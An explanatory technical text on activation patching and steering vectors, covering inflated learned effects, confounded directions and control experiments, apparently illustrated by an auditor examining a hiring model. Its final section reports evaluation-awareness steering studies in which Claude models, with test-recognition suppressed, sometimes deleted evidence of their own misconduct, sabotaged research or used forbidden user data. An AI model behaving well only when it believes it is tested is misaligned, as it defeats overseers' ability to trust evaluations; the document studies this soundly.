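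Anna's auditor can easily run the check on her edit, since she needs only the model and a collection of CVs that it accepts. A high HPC would be a strong reason to withdraw her explanation. To learn how far she can trust a low HPC, she could plant a few pathways of each kind in a copy of the hiring model and see how many of the resulting false successes the check detects.

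## Edits that move the output more than the whole state does

Suppose Anna's auditor copies the entire hidden state from a man's run into Anna's, and the log-odds of "yes" rise by 1. When the auditor instead copies only the part of that state along a direction she has trained, the log-odds rise by 2.

Results like this are common. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, scores methods for locating concepts in language models by how far their edits move the output. The median score of DAS is two to three times that of copying the whole state. In GPT-2 small, patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful reduced the log-odds for the right name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for patching the whole residual stream.

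Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a larger effect doesn't necessarily mean a method has isolated the concept more cleanly, though researchers often read it that way. They show that most of the excess comes from what the training rewards.

### What copying the whole state measures

Let $x$ be the original input and $x_2$ the input to copy from. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the answer that fits $x_2$ over the answer that fits $x$. The total effect of the input is

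$$T = z(x_2) - z(x)$$

which is how far the log-odds move when someone replaces the whole text.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare each learned patch with whole-state patching at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it isn't optimised to produce a large effect. At the last hidden state before the output, its effect is exactly $T$, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone, and the vector from the run on $x_2$ gives the answer for $x_2$. Replacing the states at every position in a layer also gives exactly $T$ if the two texts have the same number of tokens, because the later layers then receive the same input as in the run on $x_2$.

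Anna's auditor edits every position in a layer, so she can get her reference without patching. The reference is the change in the model's score when she replaces Anna's name with a man's name with the same number of tokens.

After a patch at a single position in a middle layer, the later layers still use the activations at other positions from the original run. The effect of patching the whole state at that position, $G$, is therefore usually smaller than $T$, and the researcher has to measure it.

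### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let $\Delta = h_2 - h$ be the difference between the two hidden states, and let $w$ be the gradient of $z$, which gives the change in the log-odds per unit of change in each coordinate. Patching along a direction $d$ of length one moves the state by $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$. To first order, meaning that the network is treated as linear over this distance, the effect is

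$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Whole-state patching moves the state by $\Delta$, so its effect is $w \cdot \Delta$. For any complete set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$,

$$\sum_j (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

because the left side is the same dot product in rotated coordinates. The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole, and one part can exceed the whole only if the others together move the output back.

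Take $w = (2, -1)$ and $\Delta = (1, 1)$:

| Patch | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Best single direction, (0.99, 0.16) | (1.13, 0.18) | 2.08 |
| The direction perpendicular to it | (−0.13, 0.82) | −1.08 |

The best direction lies halfway between the directions of $w$ and $\Delta$, and its effect is

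$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{2}\right) \approx 2.08$$

The edit moves the first coordinate by 1.13, slightly more than the two inputs differ there. It is still shorter overall than $\Delta$, so its length does not show this overshoot.

An excess can have a real cause. If the first coordinate represents gender and the second the reading of a career break as maternity leave, the 2 is a direct effect of gender. The whole-state patch partly hides this effect because it also removes the maternity-leave reading, which had excused the break. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a similar problem with a model's components. Some attention heads consistently push the output away from the right answer, so a researcher who leaves them out can seem to have recovered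 more than the model's full performance.

An excess can also appear when there is nothing to cancel. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, whole-state patching has an effect of 1 and the best direction has an effect of 1.21. The extra 0.21 comes from moving the second coordinate by 0.35, although the two inputs don't differ in that coordinate.

Researchers normally use one direction for many pairs of inputs. Its average effect is $d^{\top} M d$, where $M$ is the average of $\tfrac12(w\Delta^{\top} + \Delta w^{\top})$ over the pairs. The eigenvalues of $M$ add up to the average effect of whole-state patching, and the largest eigenvalue is the largest average effect any single direction can have. Researchers can compute both values before any training.

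### What the training rewards

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the intended answer becomes more probable. A direction whose patch shifts the log-odds by $2T$ therefore scores better than one whose patch shifts them by $T$, even though replacing the input shifts them by only $T$. The squared error $(e(d) - T)^2$ is lowest when the patch's effect, $e(d)$, equals $T$.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two losses at the last hidden state in fourteen models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment and facts, which gave 1,168 usable combinations of model and task. Training with either loss started from the same random directions. With cross-entropy, DAS significantly exceeded $T$ in 1,103 combinations, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$ across models. With the squared error, the median distance from $T$ was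 3%.

The size of the possible excess depends on the angle $\theta$ between the average change in the state and the direction that the output reads. If all pairs share the same reading direction,

$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{T} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which allows an effect of about 3.3 times $T$. The effect can be this large because most of the difference between two hidden states is evidently perpendicular to the direction that affects the output. Before any direction was trained, the angle predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2 to 6%, depending on the model.

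A hidden concept that opposes the edited one doesn't seem to explain these results. Some of CausalGym's tasks change the noun as well as its number, for instance from "senators" to "minister", so the change of noun might have pushed the output the other way and made the whole-state effect look small. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the median effect was still 1.20 to 2.14 times $T$.

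The excess also persists on new examples that resemble the training examples. For sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, DAS exceeded $T$ on new templates in all 13 models tested. It often no longer exceeded $T$ on examples less like the training ones. Its median effect fell to 0.45 times $T$ on sentences from *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) that differed in construction from the training sentences.

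### Effects where the whole state has none

In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched individual words in the middle layers. They tested 18,221 places that a change in the input could reach, each a part of the sentence at one layer. At 16,489 of them, DAS with cross-entropy moved the output significantly more than whole-state patching did.

One example pairs the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" with a version that uses "vile" and "hated" instead. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state at the verb moved the answer by 0.09 times $T$, while patching a learned direction there moved it by 0.86 times $T$. When the researchers held the later attention weights at their values from the original run, the effect of the learned direction fell to 0.09, so most of it had come from increasing the attention from later positions to the verb.

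A place might matter only in combination with another, in which case patching its whole state alone would understate its effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also patched each place together with one other part of the sentence and measured how much the place added. At 4,300 places, DAS had a significant positive effect but even this stronger reference did not. Judged by the output alone, these DAS effects look like those of a dormant pathway. Most were small, with a median of $0.04T$, though one in ten exceeded $0.43T$.

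The right target inside the network is $G$, not $T$. A squared error aimed at $T$ requires one word to produce the effect of the whole text, and its results exceeded $G$ by nearly as much as those of cross-entropy. When the squared error was aimed at $G$ instead, the results were close to $G$.

A difference of averages, which needs no training, also came close to $G$. But the direction halfway between that difference and the average gradient, which also needs no training, had 2.11 times the effect of whole-state patching. Training matters because it leads to such directions, but a researcher could also find one without it.

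### CausalGym's ranking

CausalGym ranks seven methods on 29 tasks in Pythia models of nine sizes. In its published scores, DAS exceeds whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size, while the other six methods together do so in 112 of 1,740. The theory predicts this, because only DAS is trained to produce a larger effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found an error in the benchmark's code that swaps the positions of the two inputs and affects 19 of the tasks. Correcting it for the five smallest models brought the difference of averages almost level with whole-state patching, but DAS remained well above both.

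DAS could also have led because it found better places to patch. To test this, the researchers rebuilt the benchmark's results for six models and applied whole-state patching at the places where DAS did best. It had about the same effect there as at its own best places, so almost all of DAS's lead came from moving the output more than whole-state patching did at the same places.

The excess can change a researcher's conclusion about where a model stores information. One task contrasts sentences that begin with "No" and "The", since "No" allows the word "any" later. In Pythia-1b, whole-state patching has its largest effect at that first word only up to layer 3, and then at later words. In layers 6 to 8, patching the whole state at the first word has an effect of at most 0.06 times $T$, but the DAS edit there has an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$. The results supported the rest of the path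 that CausalGym had described.

Some published effects above 100% are not reliable. Tigges and colleagues reported that an edit along a sentiment direction had 109.8% of the effect of replacing the input. Repeating the experiment gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85% to 137%, so the true figure could easily be 100% or less.

### A check to report with every learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps:

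1. Measure whole-state patching at the same place, alone and with one other part of the text, and use the larger effect as the reference.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and don't count it as further evidence about the place.
3. If the reference shows no positive effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

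They also advise repeating the learned patch with the attention weights held fixed. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B as multiples of $T$. The last row comes from a different sentence, about a doctor who uses the word "vaccination".

| Place | Learned direction | Whole-state reference | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
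| Last hidden state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

Comparing an edit's effect with that of patching the whole state shows whether the edit moves the output too much, but not how the edit works. In Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network, patching along the diagonal direction passes this check because it has the same effect as patching the whole state, even though it works through a dormant neuron. Interchange intervention accuracy is a poor substitute for the check. Once whole-state patching gives every intended answer, accuracy can't show that an edit moves the output even more.

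### Which edits the theory covers

The additive rule applies to patches along perpendicular directions, whether the directions come from DAS, a classifier or a difference of averages. SAE features are generally not perpendicular, so their effects need not add up, though whole-state patching is still a useful reference for them. The rule also doesn't cover erasure, which may move the state by more or less than the usual difference between women's and men's CVs.

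The rule is also only a first-order approximation. At the last hidden state, it was accurate to within a few percent in most models. The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, which caps its final scores. In the middle layers, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places, mostly through attention. The three-step check doesn't depend on the approximation, because it compares two measured effects. All the models were base models, and most of the evidence from middle layers comes from models of at most a billion parameters.

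### Steering vectors

Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't test steering. A patch along one direction can't move the state further than $\Delta$, so its first-order effect has a maximum. Steering moves the state by $\alpha v$, and its first-order effect, $\alpha\,(w \cdot v)$, keeps growing as $\alpha$ increases. Neither the formula for the largest effect nor the measured ratios therefore apply to steering.

The comparison with a natural change still applies to steering. If $v = \Delta$ and $\alpha = 1$, steering turns $h$ into $h_2$, which is the same as whole-state patching. An auditor can therefore measure how much larger her edit is than the natural difference, and test whether the natural difference has any effect at that place.

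Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested such edits on two tasks: putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. They gave each model ten examples with shuffled answers, then tried to restore the right behaviour by editing the state at the last position. As a reference, they copied in the states from a correctly ordered prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. Copying the state at the chosen layer alone had less than 2% of the reference effect. Steering vectors at that layer had 54% and 82% of the reference effect on the two tasks, respectively, but were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference. When shortened to the natural length, they had almost no effect.

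These vectors can control the answer, but they don't reproduce the state the model normally reaches at that layer. Shih and colleagues chose both settings because steering worked well there, and the model may keep the relevant information at other positions. The result therefore doesn't show how often steering works this way.

Choosing an edit's strength by its results can inflate an effect much as cross-entropy does. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) steered single SAE features to restore facts that three models could no longer recall after further training. They searched for the strength that gave the most correct answers. All twelve edits they measured were 1.93 to 4.09 times as long as the average hidden-state shift they were meant to undo. The researchers attribute this to the data they used to set the scale, but they also tried edits shorter than that shift, which gave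 fewer correct answers.

Researchers have no agreed way to choose the strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no useful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between how far apart the contrasting hidden states were and how well steering worked. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) sets the strength as a share of the hidden state's typical length, for example 10%. This prevents extreme edits, but 10% of that length can still be much larger than the distance between the hidden states for two similar CVs. A stronger edit also does not always have a larger effect. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises with the strength up to a point and then falls.

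Anna's auditor can avoid the problem of strength by patching along her difference of averages instead of steering with it. If the pairs of CVs differ mainly along that direction, the patch should have about the same average effect as whole-state patching. She would need to be more careful with a direction she had trained to flip decisions. Suppose Anna's log-odds of "yes" are −2, a man's name raises them by 1.2, and the trained direction raises them by 3. The model would still have rejected the same CV with a man's name, so the flip depends on the other 1.8. Unless the auditor can show that the name change also set off an opposing effect of that size, the trained direction's larger effect doesn't strengthen her claim that the model rejected Anna because of her gender.

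## Specificity: does the direction mean what its label says?

An edit is specific if it affects the model's decision only through the concept it is named after. Anna's auditor called her direction "woman", but that name only describes how she made it. The direction is a difference of averages, so it includes anything else that differs on average between the two sets.

### What a difference of averages picks up

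Suppose another auditor uses real CVs instead of paired copies. Of the women, 60% have worked part-time, but only 10% of the men have. Let $u_g$ be the change that gender makes to the hidden state and $u_p$ the change that part-time work makes. If everything else is balanced, the difference of averages is

$$v = u_g + 0.5\,u_p$$

If the model ignores gender but takes 2 points off a candidate's score for part-time work, adding $v$ lowers the score by 1, so the model appears to penalise women. Estimating $v$ from more CVs would make it more precise but wouldn't remove its part-time component. Occupation, writing style and length can enter the direction in the same way.

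Anna's auditor avoided most of this by changing only the name on each CV. But if the model associates women's names with clerical or part-time work, its hidden states for the two copies can still differ in that respect. That difference results from gender within the model, so it is part of gender's total effect. The employer would still want to know whether the model penalises women for being women or because it wrongly infers that they work part-time.

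Answer letters can also confound the direction. If the answer that shows the behaviour were always A in Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice pairs, the vector would partly represent the letter A.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound to measure its effect on steering vectors. They built vectors for ten concepts from a steering benchmark, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from the same number of examples, about 90% of them from one topic. With the skewed examples, a vector based on averages had a cosine of 0.849 with that topic's direction, and its steering score fell by 46%. Removing the topic direction restored the score, but researchers can only do this for confounds they know about.

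Their own method works without information about the topic. It keeps the directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts do. The resulting vector was almost perpendicular to the topic direction, and its score fell by only 12%. But the method can't remove a confound that occurs only with the target concept. If part-time work appeared only in women's CVs, for example, it would stay in the direction.

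The auditor also can't confirm the label just by checking that her direction separates women's CVs from men's. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that detect a concept well but suppress it when a researcher adds them.

### A repair that only changed the label

A direction can also contain the answer itself. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, examined an apparent repair of faulty reasoning. Their benchmark gives a model a fact and asks whether a second statement follows from it or contradicts it. If Alice is a friend of Bob, it follows that Bob is a friend of Alice. If Alice is married to Bob, the statement that Alice is married to Alice is a contradiction. Of 18 models, 12 recognised fewer than 1% of the contradictions. (Five of these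 also got more than 90% of the entailments wrong, probably because they rarely gave a readable answer.)

The main experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which answered "entailment" almost every time. Yuan and Vlachos took the model's average late-layer state when it succeeded, subtracted its average when it failed, and added the difference to its state while it answered. When they did this only on contradiction problems, accuracy rose to 100%, as it did in three other models. But any edit that makes a model write "contradiction" would score 100% on those problems. This vector probably had that effect, because the model's successes and failures on those problems differ in whether it wrote "contradiction".

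They therefore added the vector on problems that the model already solved. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and wrong "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298 out of 500. Four further results also suggest that the vector only changed the label:

- Adding a constant to the label's score, without touching the hidden states, gave the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning tests.
- Adding the vector only at the final label produced the whole improvement, while adding it only during the written reasoning produced none.
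- A vector computed after shuffling the success and failure labels worked as well as the original.
- Random vectors of equal length did not change the answers.

The last result would normally support the vector because it shows that the effect depends on the direction, but that direction still corresponded to a label.

On the three other tests, Llama answered "entailment" to every problem without steering and "contradiction" to every problem with it. Its accuracy stayed at 50% on one test, although every answer changed, and fell from 71% to 29% and from 54% to 46% on the others. Across three models and three tests, accuracy rose in five of nine cases, and Yuan and Vlachos attribute all five rises to changes in labels or format.

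This is convincing for two of the five tests, in which Qwen went from mostly answering "contradiction" to mostly answering "entailment". The other three come from a DeepSeek model that gave almost no readable answers without steering and scored 94 to 100% with it. One of these three tests had equal numbers of entailments and contradictions, so forcing a single label could not have produced a score of 100%. The vector may have let the model state answers it could already work out.

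Yuan and Vlachos ran the main test on only two models, Llama and Qwen, and Qwen solved too few of the easier problems to qualify. They also write that no steering strength restores contradictions without damaging entailments, but their table lists perfect accuracy at strengths between 0.25 and 1. The evidence for a label bias is therefore clearest at 1.5, the strength they used.

Anna's auditor can run a similar test by asking the model whether each candidate lists a driving licence. Erasing the "woman" direction should not turn correct "no" answers into "yes". The auditor can also multiply the direction by the matrix that converts the final hidden state into token scores, to see whether it directly raises the score of "yes" or "no". *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering raises the probability of tokens that score highly in this multiplication, and has unpredictable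 effects when the high-scoring tokens are unrelated.

### Changes in other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured what else changes when researchers steer a model. They applied five methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, aiming to remove refusals, reduce hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) or reduce bias. They then tested the steered models on 18 datasets. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering, $y'_d$ the score afterwards, and $P$ the set of datasets outside the target behaviour, their measure of side effects is

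$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{d \in P} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

Squaring keeps rises and falls from cancelling.

Social behaviours, such as avoiding flattery and not prolonging conversations unnecessarily, deteriorated most, by up to 76%. Removing refusals reduced accuracy on questions of commonsense morality by up to 26%, though it had little effect in one model. Steering against hallucinations shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in some cases and up to 28% to the left in others. These side effects occurred even though the researchers by default discarded edits that strongly disturbed the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Without that filter, entanglement with other behaviours often more than doubled when steering refusals and hallucinations.

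Reasoning scores moved by less than 2%, so checking only reasoning would have missed all of this. Steering can reduce scores more on other tests of ability. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) selected steering strengths that kept losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 3 percentage points. At those strengths, accuracy on 64 maths problems still fell by 10 points on average, although the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

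A direction can have side effects even if it represents only the concept on its label. A model that stops refusing might also flatter users more because both behaviours depend on a general tendency to comply. But Siu and colleagues found that two methods aimed at the same kind of hallucination in Llama had opposite effects on another kind, so at least some of the side effects must come from the particular vectors and not from the concept they share.

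### One direction, different inputs

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that steering had little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Braun tested 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model to find out why some are easier to steer than others. Steering was more reliable when the differences between contrasting pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two sets of states were well separated along the steering vector.

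Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extend this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the difference between the average states of the two sets, and the traces add up the variance within each set. The ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the model's preferences responded to steering. In artificial data with a known concept direction, it correlated at 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched that direction.

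However, a high ratio can't confirm what the direction means. In the artificial data, the two sets differed systematically only in the concept, so good separation implied the right direction. But a confound such as part-time work would also separate the sets and raise the ratio.

These measures describe whole datasets. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the response of a single input is much harder to predict. A network with more concepts than dimensions can't make all the concepts' directions perpendicular to one another. According to the hypothesis, adding a concept to an input therefore involves several overlapping directions, and their mixture varies from one input to the next.

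Gao, Zhang and colleagues draw an axis for each input from its current hidden state to one that expresses the concept. A steering vector has a part along this axis, which moves the state towards the concept, and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part helps if the target concept dominates it and hinders if other concepts do. They prove that the axis and the steering vector don't determine which of these happens, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis.

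They tested this by comparing pairs of inputs. If the axis determined how an input responds, inputs with similar axes should need similar steering strengths before the concept appears. The correlation was −0.034, practically zero. This rules out one simple predictor, but some other property of the input might still work. The auditor doesn't need to predict how Anna's CV will respond, because she can run the edit on it. But she can't assume that the direction has the same effect on that CV as on the CVs she used to find it.

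### Why an average does not explain Anna's rejection

An average effect is what remains after opposite changes cancel. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, show how to count both kinds. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and steered them to mention the hint in their written reasoning. The change in how often models mention it is

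$$\Delta = \frac{n_{\text{conv}} - n_{\text{regr}}}{n}$$

where $n_{\text{conv}}$ counts the answers that began to mention the hint under steering, $n_{\text{regr}}$ those that stopped, and $n$ all the answers. In several settings, many answers began to mention the hint but almost as many stopped, so a small average concealed a large disturbance.

Suppose the auditor erases the "woman" direction on 100 women's CVs. Twenty answers, including Anna's, change from "no" to "yes" and twelve change from "yes" to "no", so the acceptance rate rises by 8 percentage points. That average is consistent with a mild bias against women, but it doesn't describe the edit's effect on any individual woman. The model may use gender differently on different CVs, or the edit may be changing decisions that were close anyway.

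Suppose that random directions that disturb the model as much as the auditor's edit does turn about ten answers from "no" to "yes" and ten from "yes" to "no". Then half as many women as in the auditor's result would move from "no" to "yes" without any edit to gender, and Anna could be one of them. The auditor should run the random directions on Anna's CV to check. If erasing the "woman" direction raises her log-odds of "yes" by 3 and few of 200 random directions raise them by more than 0.5, a general disturbance probably doesn't explain the change.

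### Controls and what they rule out

A control direction is a random or unrelated steering vector of equal strength. Steering with it tests whether the effect depends on the original direction, while changing the question or the data tests what that direction means. The table shows what each control rules out if Anna's result still holds under it.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
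|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Any disturbance of this size would flip the answer | The direction contains another concept |
| Directions from unrelated contrast pairs | Any meaningful direction would flip it | An untested concept is responsible |
| The same question with "yes" and "no" reversed | The edit only promotes a word | The edit favours acceptance for a reason other than gender |
| Several "woman" directions from different material | The effect comes from a quirk of one set of CVs | All the sets share a confound |
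| Held-out CVs | The direction, layer or strength suits only the CVs used to choose it | The new CVs share the same confound |

**Random directions** used as controls need to disturb the model as much as the real one. Equal length doesn't guarantee that, because a network is more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore adjusted each vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. They tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B keep to the truth when a user is wrong. Random directions had 26.5% of its effect on average, so about a quarter of its apparent success didn't depend on any particular concept.

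Outperforming random directions is a weak test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost perpendicular to any given direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan tried 320 random directions, whose cosines with the real vector had a standard deviation of only 0.014, and none matched its effect. When they also used directions that the model's states commonly vary along, those with a cosine of about 0.3, or about 73 degrees from the real vector, had 73% of its effect. An edit can therefore far outperform random ones without being close to the right direction. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer.

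In Raj's experiments on four models and seven behaviours, random directions had almost no average effect, whereas the real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124. The difference may arise because Raj averaged over steering towards and away from each behaviour. If any disturbance shifts the answers the same way, that shift would cancel in the average.

A stricter version shuffles the labels. In a random half of her pairs, the auditor would count the man's copy as the woman's and compute the direction again. This looks like a way to remove gender and keep everything else, but Luo, Liang and Xuan found that shuffled directions often resemble the original. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two states in pair $i$, and $u$ the original direction at length one. The spread of the cosines between shuffled directions and the original is roughly

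$$A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}(d_i \cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}(\lVert d_i \rVert)}$$

where rms is the square root of the average square over the pairs. If much of each pair's difference lies along $u$, so does much of any shuffled combination, and rescaling it to full strength makes up for what cancelled. In their main test, a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. This may help explain why Yuan and Vlachos's shuffled vector worked so well. Shuffling also can't expose a confound, because it removes gender and anything that accompanies gender at the same time.

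**Unrelated contrast pairs** test whether the edit has an effect that edits along other meaningful directions don't. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) requires a direction for Paris to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo. The Tokyo direction must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither. In five Qwen models, between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed. Anna's auditor could build directions for part-time work, age and nationality the way she built her "woman" direction. If the part-time direction also flips Anna's answer, she should remove its overlap with the "woman" direction and repeat the edit.

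**Reversing the question** tests whether the edit changes the decision or just the word "yes" or "no". If the auditor asks whether the company should reject Anna, the edit should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Luo, Liang and Xuan similarly tested their vector both with users who were right and with users who were wrong. In three of four tests, the vector improved answers when the user was wrong but made them worse when the user was right, so it may only have made the model disagree. But when people rated free-text answers from the two models, one model corrected mistaken users more often and showed no clear loss with correct ones.

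The effect of steering can also depend on the answer format. In Raj's multiple-choice tests, steering could raise or lower the rate of hallucination, but in free text, steering either way slightly increased it. Errors in judging free text can also distort the results. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered a small Gemma model towards "evil", some of the apparent increase in evil occurred because the judging model wrongly counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil.

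**Several directions for one concept** show whether the result depends on how the auditor expressed gender. She could build one direction from names, another from pronouns and a third from memberships of women's organisations. These directions needn't be identical. Braun compared seven ways of writing the prompts and got vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. In Nguyen and colleagues' largest model, vectors built by four methods each increased mentions of the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points on one dataset. The researchers examined one of these vectors further and found that it barely changed the share of answers that followed the hint, from 32% to 35%, so it mainly affected whether the model reported the hint. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) applies a related test to a single vector, checking whether it adds the same concept to answers to different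 instructions.

**Held-out inputs** show whether an effect survives outside the data used to find it. Raj fixed the layer and strength before testing on new questions, and the average gain was almost the same, 0.124 instead of 0.125. On a new set of factual claims, Luo, Liang and Xuan found that steering shifted the model's preference towards the right answers in only one of three models and improved accuracy in none. If Anna's CV was among the few hundred that the auditor used to compute the direction or choose the layer, the auditor should repeat both steps without it and check that the answer still flips.

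## A test case: explaining good behaviour by evaluation awareness

A safety tester gives a language model free access to a company's files. Some of the files contain evidence of the model's own misconduct, and during a maintenance window the model could delete them without leaving a record. Testers call such a scenario a honeypot. The model's refusal to delete anything is reassuring only if it would also refuse in a real company, but recent models often remark that a honeypot looks like a test.

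Evaluation awareness is a model's representation of its situation as a test. The model may or may not put this into words; when it does, researchers call it verbalised awareness. Developers have used steering to find out whether evaluation awareness explains good behaviour, reasoning much as Anna's auditor does.

### The counterfactual and what would support it

The explanation to check is that the model behaved well because it took the situation for a test. The corresponding counterfactual is that the model would have behaved badly if it had represented the same situation as real. Everything else about the run stays the same, except what depends on that representation.

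This doesn't have to involve scheming. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* points out that recognising a test could simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

Good evidence for the counterfactual would have four parts:

- Weakening the representation of a test makes bad behaviour more common.
- Equally strong edits that have nothing to do with tests don't.
- The edit leaves the model's values and competence alone.
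- The representation also predicts behaviour in ordinary runs, which nobody has edited.

Good behaviour that survives the edit is harder to interpret. It counts against the explanation only if the edit really removed the awareness.

### Fourteen vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic selected fourteen vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features. Four of these, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content", had become more active on tests of misbehaviour as training went on, and the researchers found the other six less systematically. Each of the remaining four vectors was the difference between hidden states on two contrasting prompts. For "Testing vs. Conversation", one prompt described an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other described an AI talking with a user.

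The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token. They tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without making the text incoherent. The table shows the results on three tests. Deleting the evidence is an example of a misaligned action.

| Test | Verbalised awareness, unedited | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions, edited | Older Claude Sonnet 4, unedited |
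|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

All fourteen vectors significantly reduced verbalised awareness on the honeypots, but their effects on behaviour differed. The most effective led to misaligned actions on 8–9% of prompts, while most of the others did so on 1–5% of prompts or on none. Ten random SAE features reduced verbalised awareness less and never led to a misaligned action.

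In this experiment the model always chose its most probable token, and it had behaved well on all 100 prompts, so every misaligned action is a flipped decision.

The 8–9% figure is less impressive because it is the best of fourteen results. If the vectors' meanings made no difference, the largest effect among the 24 vectors would still belong to one of the fourteen 58% of the time. The zeros for all ten controls are stronger evidence. If seven of the 24 vectors had led to any misaligned actions, all seven would be among the fourteen by chance only about 1% of the time. But the controls match the four contrast vectors less exactly, because those vectors varied in length, while the controls had the same length as the other SAE features.

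Anthropic also steered the model during 50 automated audits, in which another AI model plays out a scenario over several turns. Suppressing "Fake or suspicious content" or a "Fictional vs. Real" vector increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one audit, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". The unedited model left the data out. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy, so the edit had evidently not removed its knowledge of the rule.

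An earlier snapshot of the same model reacted more strongly. Almost every vector reduced its verbalised awareness to zero, and in some cases it then misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the finished model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model had also improved in ways that don't depend on it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and later models

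For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used only contrast vectors. Two came from the "Testing vs. Conversation" and "Fiction vs. Real" pairs, and the other two from system prompts that Hua and colleagues wrote for a 2025 paper on steering evaluation-aware models to act as if deployed. The controls were now contrast vectors too, which are a more demanding comparison than random features. Anthropic built them from sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

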